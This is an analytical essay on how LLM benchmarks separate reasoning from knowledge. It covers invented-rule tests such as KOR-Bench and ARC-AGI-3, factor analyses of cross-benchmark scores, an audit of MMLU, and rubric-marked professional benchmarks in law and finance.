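One cipher item uses a table that turns each letter into a key and a number of presses, as on an old mobile phone. F is 3^3, the third letter on key 3, and G is 4^1. The model has to decrypt "3^34^1", and the correct answer is FG. Qwen2.5-7B answered FO. The item includes all the information needed to solve it, so the error can't be due to a missing fact.

The counterfactual items show most clearly that the rule determines the answer. In one, the model must choose the most reliable way to preserve food in a world whose description includes an extremely cold mineral called Iceburst Stone. The right answer is the stone, but the options also include refrigeration, the real-world answer. GPT-4o gave the real-world answer to 4.8% of such questions with the descriptions and to 81.6% without them.

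The puzzles fit the definition much less well. GPT-4o did almost as well without the rules as with them, perhaps because it already knew how to play sudoku and many of the other games. Some puzzles also depend on vocabulary. One asks for the fewest steps from "head" to "tale", changing one letter at a time and using only valid words. The answer key gives five, but a solver who knows "hele", an old word meaning to cover, can do it in four (head, held, hele, hale, tale). This better answer would be marked wrong, even though the rule doesn't specify a dictionary.

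Invented rules reduce the knowledge a test requires, but some of the operation items still need mathematics that the prompt doesn't teach. For example, one rule defines a ★ b as the integral of 2x from a to b, which a solver who has never learned calculus can't apply.

The scores come from models that are now two years old, so they don't show what current models can do, but the differences between task types are still informative. o1-preview, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, beat GPT-4o by 40 points on ciphers and 20 on puzzles, but by less than 3 on operations and counterfactual questions. Better recall of outside facts probably doesn't explain the cipher gap, because the prompt supplies the method. Ciphers often require a long series of exact steps, and one mistake can make the answer wrong. IsoSci's problems are too short to have revealed an advantage in carrying out many steps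 accurately.

### A close correlation with MMLU

Across 21 models, KOR-Bench scores correlated at about 0.94 with MMLU-Pro and 0.87 with MMLU. Ma and colleagues take the higher correlation with MMLU-Pro as support for their design, since MMLU-Pro was designed to put more weight on reasoning than MMLU. This is a successful prediction of the kind Freiesleben wants benchmark builders to make.

KOR-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.87 with MMLU scores, which is high for a test that is supposed to need little knowledge. But the 21 models varied greatly in size, and larger models tend to both know more and reason better. Almost any two difficult tests will rank such a group in a similar order, so the correlation doesn't show that MMLU measures reasoning or that KOR-Bench measures knowledge. Comparing models of similar size that differ in how much they know would be more informative.

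### ARC-AGI-3: rules the solver has to discover

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) goes further and introduces a set of turn-based, game-like environments that give no rules or instructions and use no language. The player has to find out what the actions do and what the goal is. The games draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be counted.

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the test, checks that people can solve its tasks. For the earlier ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples, it recruited members of the public. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every task was solved by at least two people with no special training. This is a sensible check for any test meant to require little knowledge. For example, if lawyers did much better than other people on questions about an invented legal code, the questions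 would probably depend on something lawyers know.

In March 2026, people could solve all the ARC-AGI-3 environments, while the leading models scored below 1%. By November the leading models had caught up. The table shows some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 95.8 | 100.00 |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2 | 99.09 |
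| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Anthropic Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3 | 2.82 |
| Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small | 81.7 | 2.55 |

The smaller models' results show that tests requiring no specialist knowledge don't all measure the same reasoning ability. Inkling 2 Small solved most of ARC-AGI-2 but almost none of ARC-AGI-3. Neither test requires specialist knowledge, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Unlike ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to explore, remember what happened and plan over many turns.

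Memory can greatly affect a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which let it carry forward notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with a set-up that also preserved its internal reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations. The model and the games were the same, so the 37-point difference came from how much of its earlier work it could reuse. The near-perfect scores in the table probably also depend on set-ups of this kind.

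A set-up can also bring knowledge back into the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said in response to OpenAI's results that general settings available to every customer are fair, but software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format is not. Training data raises the same concern. Once an invented rule has been public for a year, a new model may have seen it along with the answers, so benchmark builders need to keep some rules private or write new ones regularly.

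### Do invented puzzles leave out what professionals do?

Much of a lawyer's work is deciding which rules apply, which facts matter and whether the evidence is good enough to act on. Lawyers rarely get one complete rule and a question that it settles. Someone could fairly object that we learn little about legal or medical reasoning from a test without these decisions, however well it controls for knowledge.

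Recent results give the objection some support. Chartography, a test by the data company Surge AI, measures how well models read specialised charts, such as the survival curves used in medicine and the candlestick charts used in finance. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists scores of 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon and 71% for GPT-6 Astra. Both models are close to perfect on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at unfamiliar games evidently doesn't guarantee skill at reading specialised charts.

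*K-Bench* (2026) tested models on real requests from scientists. On average across all models, the ratings were 6.68 for reasoning quality, 6.22 for scientific accuracy and 5.50 for the quality of the files and other products the models made. A model can reason well and still deliver poor work, but the gaps here are modest. The lowest rating also covers only the tasks that called for such a product, and those tasks may have been harder.

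Supporters of invented rules can reply that these tests are meant to help explain professional scores, not to replace professional tests. Using both kinds of test can narrow down why a model fails, which neither could do alone. If a model fails at both charts and games that need no expertise, general weaknesses in reasoning or memory could be behind both failures. Gemini 4 Argon fails only at the charts, so its errors more likely come from misreading the image, not knowing the field's conventions or misjudging what matters.

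Invented rules can also resemble professional work much more closely than a cipher does. Suppose a fictional country lets people exclude from tax up to 40,000 crowns of profit on the sale of a boat if they kept it in its home harbour for at least 18 of the 36 months before the sale. A man bought his boat for 90,000 crowns and moored it there on 1 January 2021. He moved it away on 1 March 2024 and sold it for 150,000 on 1 July 2025. The boat was in the harbour for 20 of the 36 months, so he excludes 40,000 of his 60,000 crowns of profit and pays tax on the other 20,000.

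The steps are the same as in the American house-sale item. If a model solves the boat problem but not the house problem, a plausible cause is that it doesn't know a tax rule, although the results on a single pair could still differ by luck. Fifty such pairs, each run several times, would give fairly good evidence of how well a model applies tax rules in general. As in the open-book test, the builder could also add rules for rented and inherited boats.

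Some judgement is still hard to test this way. Suppose the boat spent three of those 20 months in a repair yard across the river. If the yard doesn't count as part of the harbour, the owner has only 17 months and must pay tax on the whole 60,000 crowns. A real tax lawyer would look at how courts had treated similar cases and what the exclusion was for. The builder could invent those court decisions too, but lawyers might still disagree about the result, and a single answer key would mark some good arguments wrong.

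## Do scores in different fields rise and fall together?

Matched pairs and invented rules both require writing new items. Another method needs only existing scores from many models on a broad benchmark. If one ability drives performance in every field, models that do well in law should also do well in medicine and engineering. If each field depends mostly on its own facts, a model's law score should be a poor guide to its medical score.

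Scores in different fields are very closely related. On MMLU, a typical pair of subjects has a correlation above 0.9. Human doctors' scores on two single cases have a far lower correlation, 0.1 to 0.3, although a score on one case is much noisier than an average over a hundred or more questions. The correlation between fields is hard to explain because better reasoning and wider knowledge would both raise a model's scores in every field.

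### Correlation, factor analysis and item response theory

Squaring the correlation between two sets of scores gives the share of variation they have in common, so two sets with a correlation of 0.9 share 81% of their variation.

Factor analysis starts with the correlations between all pairs of tests and looks for a few hidden dimensions, or factors, that could have produced them. With one factor, and with all scores on a common scale, the model is:

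score on a test = loading × factor + a part specific to that test

A test's loading shows how strongly it depends on the factor. Suppose law has a loading of 0.9, medicine 0.8 and engineering 0.7. The correlation between two tests should then be the product of their loadings, which is 0.72 for law and medicine. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variation that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for law, 64% for medicine and 49% for engineering, an average of 65%. If the actual correlation between law and medicine were 0.85, something besides this factor would also have to connect them, such as skill at reading long case histories.

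A general factor is one on which every test has a substantial loading. Some researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the tests that captures the most variation. It doesn't set aside the variation specific to each test, so the percentage of variation explained tends to be higher than in factor analysis.

Item response theory works with single items instead of whole tests. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out that a plain average treats all items as interchangeable, which they almost never are. The two-parameter formula allows for two differences between them:

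P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2. When a is zero, every model has the same chance, so the item doesn't measure ability. The basic version gives each model a single θ. To test whether two groups of items need different abilities, researchers can give each model a separate θ for each group and estimate the correlation between the two.

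### One dimension

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a factor analysis on 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. They conclude that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports an even stronger pattern. Across 19 models, the first principal component captured 90% of the variation in scores on MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two mathematics benchmarks and a programming benchmark.

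Part of that is progress over time. The weakest of the 19 models, Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat, came out in July 2023, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview, in September 2024. Newer models did better on everything, which makes any two benchmarks correlate. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%.

The share also depended on when the models were released. On four of the benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that the general factor weakened once companies began to build specialised reasoning models. That is plausible, but four models are far too few to show it, since the first component would account for at least a third of the variation among them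 even if their scores were random.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one. But all five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, so each model's remainders add up to about zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −0.25 whatever the models can do.

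Scores in competition mathematics still correlated positively with those on GPQA Diamond (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). But the correlation between competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond dropped from 0.92 in the first of those periods to 0.13 in the next.

### Two, three or eight dimensions

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 early models on 27 tasks and identified three factors, named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Together, these explained 82% of the variation in scores. MMLU had a loading of 0.64 on reasoning and 0.45 on comprehension, which fits the view that it tests a mixture of abilities.

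The factors' names are the researchers' interpretation. TruthfulQA, which they had classed as a test of domain knowledge, had one of the highest loadings on the reasoning factor. Questions from the law school admission test, which need no legal knowledge, loaded at only 0.46, and a second method of analysis did not assign them to any factor. The three factors also reproduced the observed correlations poorly, scoring 0.70 on a fit index where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

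Two closely related OpenAI models may be responsible for much of the reasoning factor. Text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, the next model scored 1.04, and most of the others were slightly below zero. Those two models account for 78% of the variation in these scores. The factor could therefore reflect anything that set them apart from the other 27, including better training in following instructions.

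In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample of 591 language models, with scores on 12 tests, most of them made from MMLU questions. Drawing on a theory of human intelligence, they expected separate factors for reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and mathematics, but that structure did not work. The statistical model that best described the scores had a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variation, and a weaker factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests.

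In one study of language models, the average correlation between two tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A set of questions on international law, business ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.98 with a set on health, while two sets of elementary mathematics questions correlated at only 0.35. The correlation between two sets of questions therefore doesn't show whether they cover the same subject.

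Luck explains some of the difference, because the mathematics sets had only 51 and 41 questions and average scores of 33% and 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But correcting for the tests' reliability raises the correlation only from 0.35 to about 0.44, so there must be other causes.

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The tasks included summarising documents, holding conversations and judging ethical questions, which made differences more likely to appear. GPQA loaded mainly on a factor they called graduate-level reasoning, while TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was grouped with long-document comprehension.

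The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding how many to keep. Maimon and colleagues kept factors that explained more variation than a single task would, and aimed to cover 85% of the total. Haznitrama and colleagues used a stricter rule, keeping a factor only if it explained more variation than one from random data would. Maimon and colleagues acknowledge that eight factors is a workable number for their tasks but not the only correct one. A benchmark paper that reports a number of factors should therefore specify the tasks and the rule that produced it.

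### Which MMLU subjects go their own way

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, used the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 questions in 56 subjects of a single benchmark, MMLU. The correlations between subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916.

They then used item response theory to estimate each model's general ability and its ability in each subject. The table shows how closely the model rankings in some subjects match the general ranking.

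| MMLU subject | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 1.000 |
| Logical fallacies | 0.996 |
| Professional accounting | 0.995 |
| Professional law | 0.993 |
| Professional medicine | 0.988 |
| Electrical engineering | 0.962 |
| Formal logic | 0.961 |
| High school mathematics | 0.886 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.847 |
| Global facts | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | 0.442 |

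The values near 1 are partly a product of the method, which pulls each subject's estimate towards the general one unless there is strong evidence that they differ. This makes the exceptions more noteworthy. Most are in mathematics and physics, the subjects in which long reasoning raised scores most. But global facts, which depends on recall about as much as any subject, is also an exception. Global facts and college mathematics are among the smallest subjects, with about 100 questions each, so some of their independence may be noise.

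On this evidence, a general ability estimated from MMLU is more closely related to scores in clinical knowledge and law than to scores in mathematics. This doesn't show that the ability is just knowledge, since law questions need reasoning too. But someone choosing a model for engineering calculations should check its scores in the mathematics subjects separately.

Even when scores are highly correlated, differences between subjects can change how models rank. When Xie and colleagues treated all 56 subjects as measuring a single ability, 271 models dropped by more than 1,000 places. These models had done well on questions in subjects such as moral scenarios, professional law and elementary mathematics that didn't fit the common pattern.

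Testers can also use the study's method to look for faulty questions with little effort. The estimated discrimination was zero for 19.6% of the questions. On average, models got only 17.1% of these right, worse than guessing, and the models with the highest general ability tended to do slightly worse than the others. Such a question may have a very tempting wrong option, or its answer key may be wrong. Many of these questions were in virology, college chemistry and professional law, where the experts who checked MMLU by hand also found many flaws.

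### The audit of MMLU

Paquin and Jain tested whether MMLU's STEM questions and its other questions measure the same ability. They used the benchmark's own grouping, which puts 19 subjects in STEM and the other 38 outside it. They fitted the two-parameter formula to the answers of 1,000 open-weight models, giving each model one ability for STEM and another for everything else.

The two abilities correlated at 0.965. A simpler check, which compared equally long sets of questions from each side and corrected for noise, gave 0.977. Both figures are below 1 by more than chance would explain, so Paquin and Jain conclude that the two groups of questions don't measure one interchangeable ability.

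They are right in a strict statistical sense, but the difference is small. A correlation of 0.965 means that the two abilities share 93% of their variation. Paquin and Jain also hid 5% of the answers, about 700,000, and had both versions of the model predict them. The version with two abilities predicted them better, and the improvement was very unlikely to be luck, but it raised the probability given to the actual answer by an average of less than 0.04%.

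Of the 50 models with the best total scores, 92% were also in the top 50 on the non-science questions, and 78% were on the science questions. If a company chose from the overall top 50 for scientific work, 22% of its candidates would be outside the top 50 on the science questions.

The 92% is unsurprising because non-science questions make up 78% of the test, so comparing them with the total largely means comparing a score with itself. Paquin and Jain ran two controls for the science questions, which change how the result should be interpreted.

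| Questions used for the second ranking | Share of the top 50 that lost their place |
|---|---|
| All non-science questions | 8% |
| All science questions | 22% |
| Random questions, as many as in science | 14.4% |
| Random groups of 19 whole subjects | 22.4% |

A shorter test has more noise, so even randomly chosen questions displaced 14.4% of the models. Random groups of 19 subjects displaced 22.4%, as many as the sciences did. Any 19 subjects suit some models better than others, and this is no more true of the sciences than of a random selection. Paquin and Jain acknowledge that the 22% is not independent evidence of separate abilities. It is still a useful warning to anyone who needs a model for a particular set of subjects, scientific or not.

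One difference remained after the non-science questions were cut to the same number as the science questions. The non-science ranking still agreed slightly better with the overall ranking than the science ranking did.

### Does MMLU mainly measure retrieval?

The audit's main conclusion is that MMLU's total score "primarily evaluates a model's factual retrieval capacity rather than its reasoning ability". This follows from the results above only if the science questions test reasoning and the others test recall. Paquin and Jain admit that this split, which puts college biology with the science questions and formal logic with the others, is imperfect. A correlation between science and non-science scores is therefore only indirect evidence about reasoning and retrieval.

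They also tried to measure reasoning more directly. A program analysed the wording of every question for conditions, comparisons and other operations, and estimated its depth, the length of the chain of operations the solver had to follow. Each extra unit of depth went with an increase in difficulty of 0.060 in science and 0.062 outside it. If the non-science questions mainly tested retrieval, the increase should have been smaller for them.

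Paquin and Jain compared nine features of the wording, and only the share of words that name people, places and similar things differed between the two groups under the strictest test. More names went with harder questions in science but made no difference elsewhere. Paquin and Jain suggest that names add constraints to a scientific problem but serve as memory cues in other subjects, which is possible but has little to do with measuring retrieval. All nine features together explained only about 7% of the differences in difficulty in science and 4% outside it.

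Another of Paquin and Jain's results shows how guessing can create a misleading pattern. As reasoning depth increased, stronger models' scores seemed to fall much more than weaker models' scores, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and the effect of depth. But when they simulated models without this tendency, they got a correlation of −0.90. Weak models already score close to the 25% that guessing provides, so their scores can't fall much further. After Paquin and Jain built guessing into the formula, a small effect remained.

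The audit's headline could still be correct. Long reasoning barely raised MMLU scores in law, medicine and many other subjects, which is consistent with a test that depends heavily on recall. But the audit's data mainly show that MMLU's science and non-science scores are nearly interchangeable. They don't show whether the ability behind both is retrieval, reasoning or a mixture.

### Why a general factor need not be reasoning

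Larger models trained on more text tend to recall more facts and reason better, so knowledge and reasoning can rise together even if they are separate abilities. The table shows six invented models, two of each size. In each pair, one model is better at recalling facts and the other at reasoning.

| Model | Score on a recall test (%) | Score on logic puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small, better at recall | 35 | 25 |
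| Small, better at reasoning | 25 | 35 |
| Medium, better at recall | 60 | 50 |
| Medium, better at reasoning | 50 | 60 |
| Large, better at recall | 85 | 75 |
| Large, better at reasoning | 75 | 85 |

Across all six models, scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.89, and the first principal component captures 94% of the variation. But in any pair of models of the same size, the one with the higher knowledge score has the lower reasoning score. A researcher who looked only at the overall figures might well infer a single general ability, which the same-size comparisons don't support.

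Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies mostly reflects the size of the language models. Kearns built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences its capabilities, and its capabilities influence its scores, with some allowance for measurement error. When Kearns applied this statistical model to a large set of results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared. It also fitted the data better than an ordinary factor analysis, after a penalty for complexity, and predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set more accurately than a rival method based on size.

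But size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), can't be the whole explanation. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, which leaves about 70% of the factor's variation unexplained. The amount and quality of the training text, and the later training in how to answer questions, probably explain much of the rest, but these too can improve knowledge and reasoning together.

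Memorised answers could have the same effect. If a developer trains a model on MMLU's published questions, its scores will rise in all 57 subjects. In Xie and colleagues' ranking, 17 of the top 20 models come from a single series, and leaderboard users had questioned its unusually high results. A few such models won't create a general factor in a sample of thousands, but widespread leaks of the questions would strengthen one.

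Psychologists have had the same argument about people for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman attributed the correlations between mental tests to a single general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if people had many small abilities and each test used a different but overlapping set of them. Thomson's explanation fits broad benchmarks fairly well. Questions on tort law and thyroid surgery both require a model to understand English, keep track of a long description and choose one of four options, and a model that is bad at any of these will do badly in both fields.

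A test of reasoning may also have little connection with the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models picture puzzles based on Raven's matrices, a classic test of human reasoning in which the solver completes a pattern. The scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2. The second figure comes from just six models, and it might reflect skill with images more than reasoning, because both tests use visual patterns. Still, models that ranked high on the general factor evidently did not always score high on these puzzles.

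### How the choice of models changes the result

Scores in different fields are usually less correlated in a sample of similar models than in one that runs from very weak to very strong, partly because similar models differ only slightly and noise makes up more of the difference. Even when the correlation over a whole sample is above 0.9, the top-scoring model can vary by profession.

The large samples are also less varied than they look. Members of the public made about 98% of Xie and colleagues' models by adjusting or merging a small number of released models. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models include only 869 distinct ones, which come from 50 combinations of model family and size. Two versions of the same model share most of its strengths and gaps, so the second adds little evidence about whether scores in law and medicine rise and fall together.

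Removing near-copies doesn't necessarily change the factors. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models, and their results were very similar whether they kept 2,415, 1,599 or 591. But the models that remain are still related to each other. Their study, the audit, Kearns's thesis and the work by Xie and colleagues also all use data from leaderboards run by Hugging Face, so they aren't four independent confirmations of a general factor. These leaderboards mostly cover open models from 2024 or earlier.

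Kearns points out that samples of models also differ from human samples because companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and because the whole population changes within months. A factor that describes one year's models may not describe the next year's.

### Comparing models that know the same amount

To find out whether reasoning explains why scores in different fields rise and fall together, a tester needs to compare models that differ in reasoning but not in knowledge. The tester can give all the models a recall test on the facts that the benchmark's fields require, then compare only those with similar recall scores. If the models that do better in law among these also do better in medicine, a difference in knowledge is less likely to be the reason.

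When too few models match, a partial correlation does roughly the same job. It estimates what the correlation between law and medicine would be among models with equal recall scores:

(r_LM − r_LK × r_MK) ÷ √((1 − r_LK²) × (1 − r_MK²))

Here r_LM is the correlation between law and medicine scores, and r_LK and r_MK are their correlations with the recall test. The next table assumes that r_LM is 0.90 and that r_LK and r_MK are equal.

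| Correlation of each field with recall | Correlation between law and medicine at equal recall |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | about 0 |

The same correlation of 0.90 could thus be almost entirely due to knowledge or mostly due to something else. The result depends heavily on the quality of the recall test. If that test is short or covers the wrong facts, its correlations with law and medicine will be too low, and the result will still include some of the effect of knowledge. The opposite error is also possible. Thinking helps models recall facts, so a recall score may include some of the ability that the tester wants to isolate.

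Among models with equal recall, scores in different fields might still rise and fall together because of reading skill or familiarity with the answer format. A prediction of the kind Freiesleben recommends can help check this. If reasoning is the link, these models' law and medicine scores should correlate more strongly with their scores on logic puzzles than with their scores on reading comprehension.

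A tester could also apply factor analysis to open-book scores, where every question comes with the rules and facts needed to answer it. Models should then differ much less in what they know, so a general factor would be better evidence of shared reasoning than one found in ordinary scores. None of the factor studies described here did this. It would require a few dozen models from different families, preferably with several of similar size, because larger models have other advantages that would also affect the scores.

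## Professional tasks marked against expert criteria

Most of the tests described so far use questions with one right answer. But lawyers, analysts and engineers mostly produce advice, reports and plans, and two good reports can look quite different. To score such work, several benchmarks use a rubric, a list of expert criteria against which a person or a language model marks each answer. The criteria are often labelled, for example as "legal accuracy" or "reasoning", so a rubric might make it possible to score knowledge and reasoning separately within a single answer.

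### From a prompt to a score

*Xpertbench*, a benchmark from ByteDance, includes a finance task with its full rubric. The model plays an analyst at a credit rating agency and compares two American defence companies, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, for 2023. It has to find figures in their annual reports, calculate ratios and explain the differences.

A language model drafts the criteria from the prompt and an expert's reference answer, and experts then revise them. Each criterion must check one thing that an answer either does or doesn't do. The experts weight each one from 1 to 10, and another expert reviews the result. The Lockheed task has 12 criteria worth 105 points.

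| What the answer must do | Points |
|---|---|
| Calculate each company's ratio of new orders to sales (about 1.16 and 1.14) | 10 + 10 |
| Explain what a ratio above 1 means | 10 |
| Name each company's most profitable division and give its profit margin | 4 × 10 |
| Calculate free cash flow as a share of net earnings (90.0% and 102.1%) | 7 + 7 |
| Link the difference between the divisions to technology or market position | 7 |
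| Say that Northrop is more efficient at generating cash, and credit its management of working capital | 7 |
| Summarise what drove the differences between the companies | 7 |

An answer's score is the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total points available. Suppose an answer loses 10 points for dividing Northrop's whole backlog of orders, instead of only the new orders, by its sales. It loses another 7 for explaining Northrop's cash flow differently from the criteria. It scores 88 out of 105, or 84%.

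The second deduction could be unfair. In 2023 Northrop took a charge of about $1.2 billion after tax for expected losses on its B-21 bomber, which reduced that year's earnings by more than it reduced cash. Without the charge, Northrop's free cash flow would have been about 65% of earnings, well below Lockheed's 90%. An analyst who noticed this would have a better explanation than the rubric's but might get no points for it.

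Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro marks the answers, guided by an expert's marking of another answer to the same task. When it compared answers, its judgments agreed with experts' 52 percentage points more often than they disagreed, which means 76% agreement if there were no ties.

In the published education example, the prompt calls for a script in which Confucius and Socrates debate life and death, but the rubric is for a lesson on reading digital clocks. This mismatch may be only in the paper's appendix, though if the benchmark also contains it, an excellent script would score close to zero.

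### Who sets the tasks and who marks them

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) covers law and finance because they are among the most common professional uses of chatbots and because mistakes in them have serious consequences. For the benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks based on questions that they or their clients might ask. Each task has a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, for a total of 19,356.

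PRBench also has negative criteria, for things a good answer should avoid, so its weights run from −10 to 10. The formula, which follows OpenAI's health benchmark HealthBench, is:

Score = sum of the weights of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive weights

If the positive weights add up to 100, an answer that earns 60 points but makes a mistake weighted −8 scores 52%. OpenAI's o4-mini marks which criteria each answer meets. Its chance-corrected agreement with experts was 0.60, about the same as the 0.59 between two experts.

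Wang and colleagues chose two scientific and two business fields for ProfBench because earlier benchmarks with expert rubrics had mostly covered health and machine learning. The 38 experts who wrote the tasks spent 10 to 20 hours on each and were not allowed to use language models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b marks the answers. It was cheap to run, and its marks showed little bias towards any of the three models whose answers experts had also marked.

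*Xpertbench* covers seven fields, chosen for their economic contribution, complexity and effect on society. As with other benchmarks, the field names need checking against the tasks themselves. For example, the sample task for engineering and applied sciences is about cutting bacterial DNA with enzymes.

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Among the occupations in each sector that mostly involve computer work, it includes those with the highest total pay across all workers. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks, about 30 for each occupation. Experts in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties, so it can't be divided into knowledge and reasoning.

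| Benchmark | Tasks per field | Who marks | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | 600 in finance, 500 in law | o4-mini | Finance 59.5%, law 61.2% (Muse Spark 1.3, late 2026) |
| ProfBench | 20 each in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting | gpt-oss-120b | 65.9% (GPT-5, September 2025) |
| *Xpertbench* | 75 to 329 in seven fields | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.2% (Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026) |
| GDPval | About 30 in each of 44 occupations | Human experts | 70.9% wins or ties (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |

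The PRBench scores come from leaderboards kept by Scale Labs, part of the company that built the benchmark. Scores in different rows aren't comparable, and newer models have probably beaten some of the older scores.

### Which criteria check facts and which check reasoning?

The published categories can be sorted by whether they check a fact, its application to the case, or presentation. The next table includes a fourth benchmark with rubrics, *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which has 649 open-ended tasks on Chinese law.

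| Benchmark | Fact | Application | Presentation | Mixed or something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench, law | Legal accuracy | Application of law to the facts | Instruction following | Procedure, uncertainty, usefulness, risk, extra insight |
| PRBench, finance | None | None | Instruction following | Financial accuracy, showing the work, uncertainty, usefulness, risk, extra insight |
| ProfBench | Extraction | Reasoning | Style | None |
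| *Xpertbench* | Factual correctness | Logical coherence, depth of analysis | Language, formatting | Domain expertise, completeness, safety and others |
| *LEXRUBRIC* | Legal accuracy | Reasoning and logic | Clarity and structure | Completeness, task compliance, ethics |

PRBench's "financial accuracy" category is hard to classify as knowledge or reasoning because it covers both getting the facts right and applying financial principles correctly. Labels can also be wrong for individual criteria. In ProfBench's sample task, one "reasoning" criterion requires the answer to state that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments. That is a fact, though a model could perhaps infer it from other evidence.

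ProfBench most clearly tests whether the categories measure different things. Models normally receive documents with each task, but Wang and colleagues withheld them from OpenAI's o3, then let it search the web instead. The table shows the percentage of criteria o3 met.

| What o3 could use | Extraction | Reasoning | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the prompt | 43.3 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| Web search | 51.1 | 57.9 | 60.8 |
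| The documents | 60.4 | 61.8 | 63.0 |

Providing the documents raised extraction scores by 17 points and reasoning scores by 7 but left style scores unchanged, which is roughly what one would expect from the labels. A smaller model, o4-mini, showed a similar pattern. The reasoning score could rise without any improvement in the model's reasoning, because a model can't draw the right conclusion from a figure it doesn't have. Without the documents, models also often asked for the missing figures instead of writing the report.

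Changing a model's reasoning effort separated extraction from reasoning less well. When GPT-5 went from minimal to high effort, its extraction score rose by 4.6 points and its reasoning score by 4.9. More thinking may have helped it find facts in the documents, much as it helps models recall facts from training. ProfBench's reasoning score therefore does not measure reasoning alone, and its extraction score partly measures careful reading.

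*LEXRUBRIC* gives separate scores for legal accuracy and for reasoning and logic. These are some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Legal accuracy | Reasoning and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.5 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 69.5 | 77.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.6 | 72.2 |
| LegalOne-8B, a small legal model | 61.7 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.8 | 63.9 |

GPT-5.2 was 24 points behind LegalOne-8B in accuracy but only 3 behind in reasoning. This suggests that it knew less Chinese law but could still build an argument. The overall scores, 56.4% for GPT-5.2 and 65.1% for LegalOne-8B, don't show this difference.

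GPT-5.2's accuracy score may understate its legal knowledge. In one published example, the task is to determine who gets paid first when a car is subject to a repair lien, a mortgage and a pledge. The model earns 26 points for giving the correct order and the principles behind it, but none on three criteria that require it to cite articles of the Civil Code. As in *CLaw*, a model can lose points for omitting a rule's number even if it has learned the rule.

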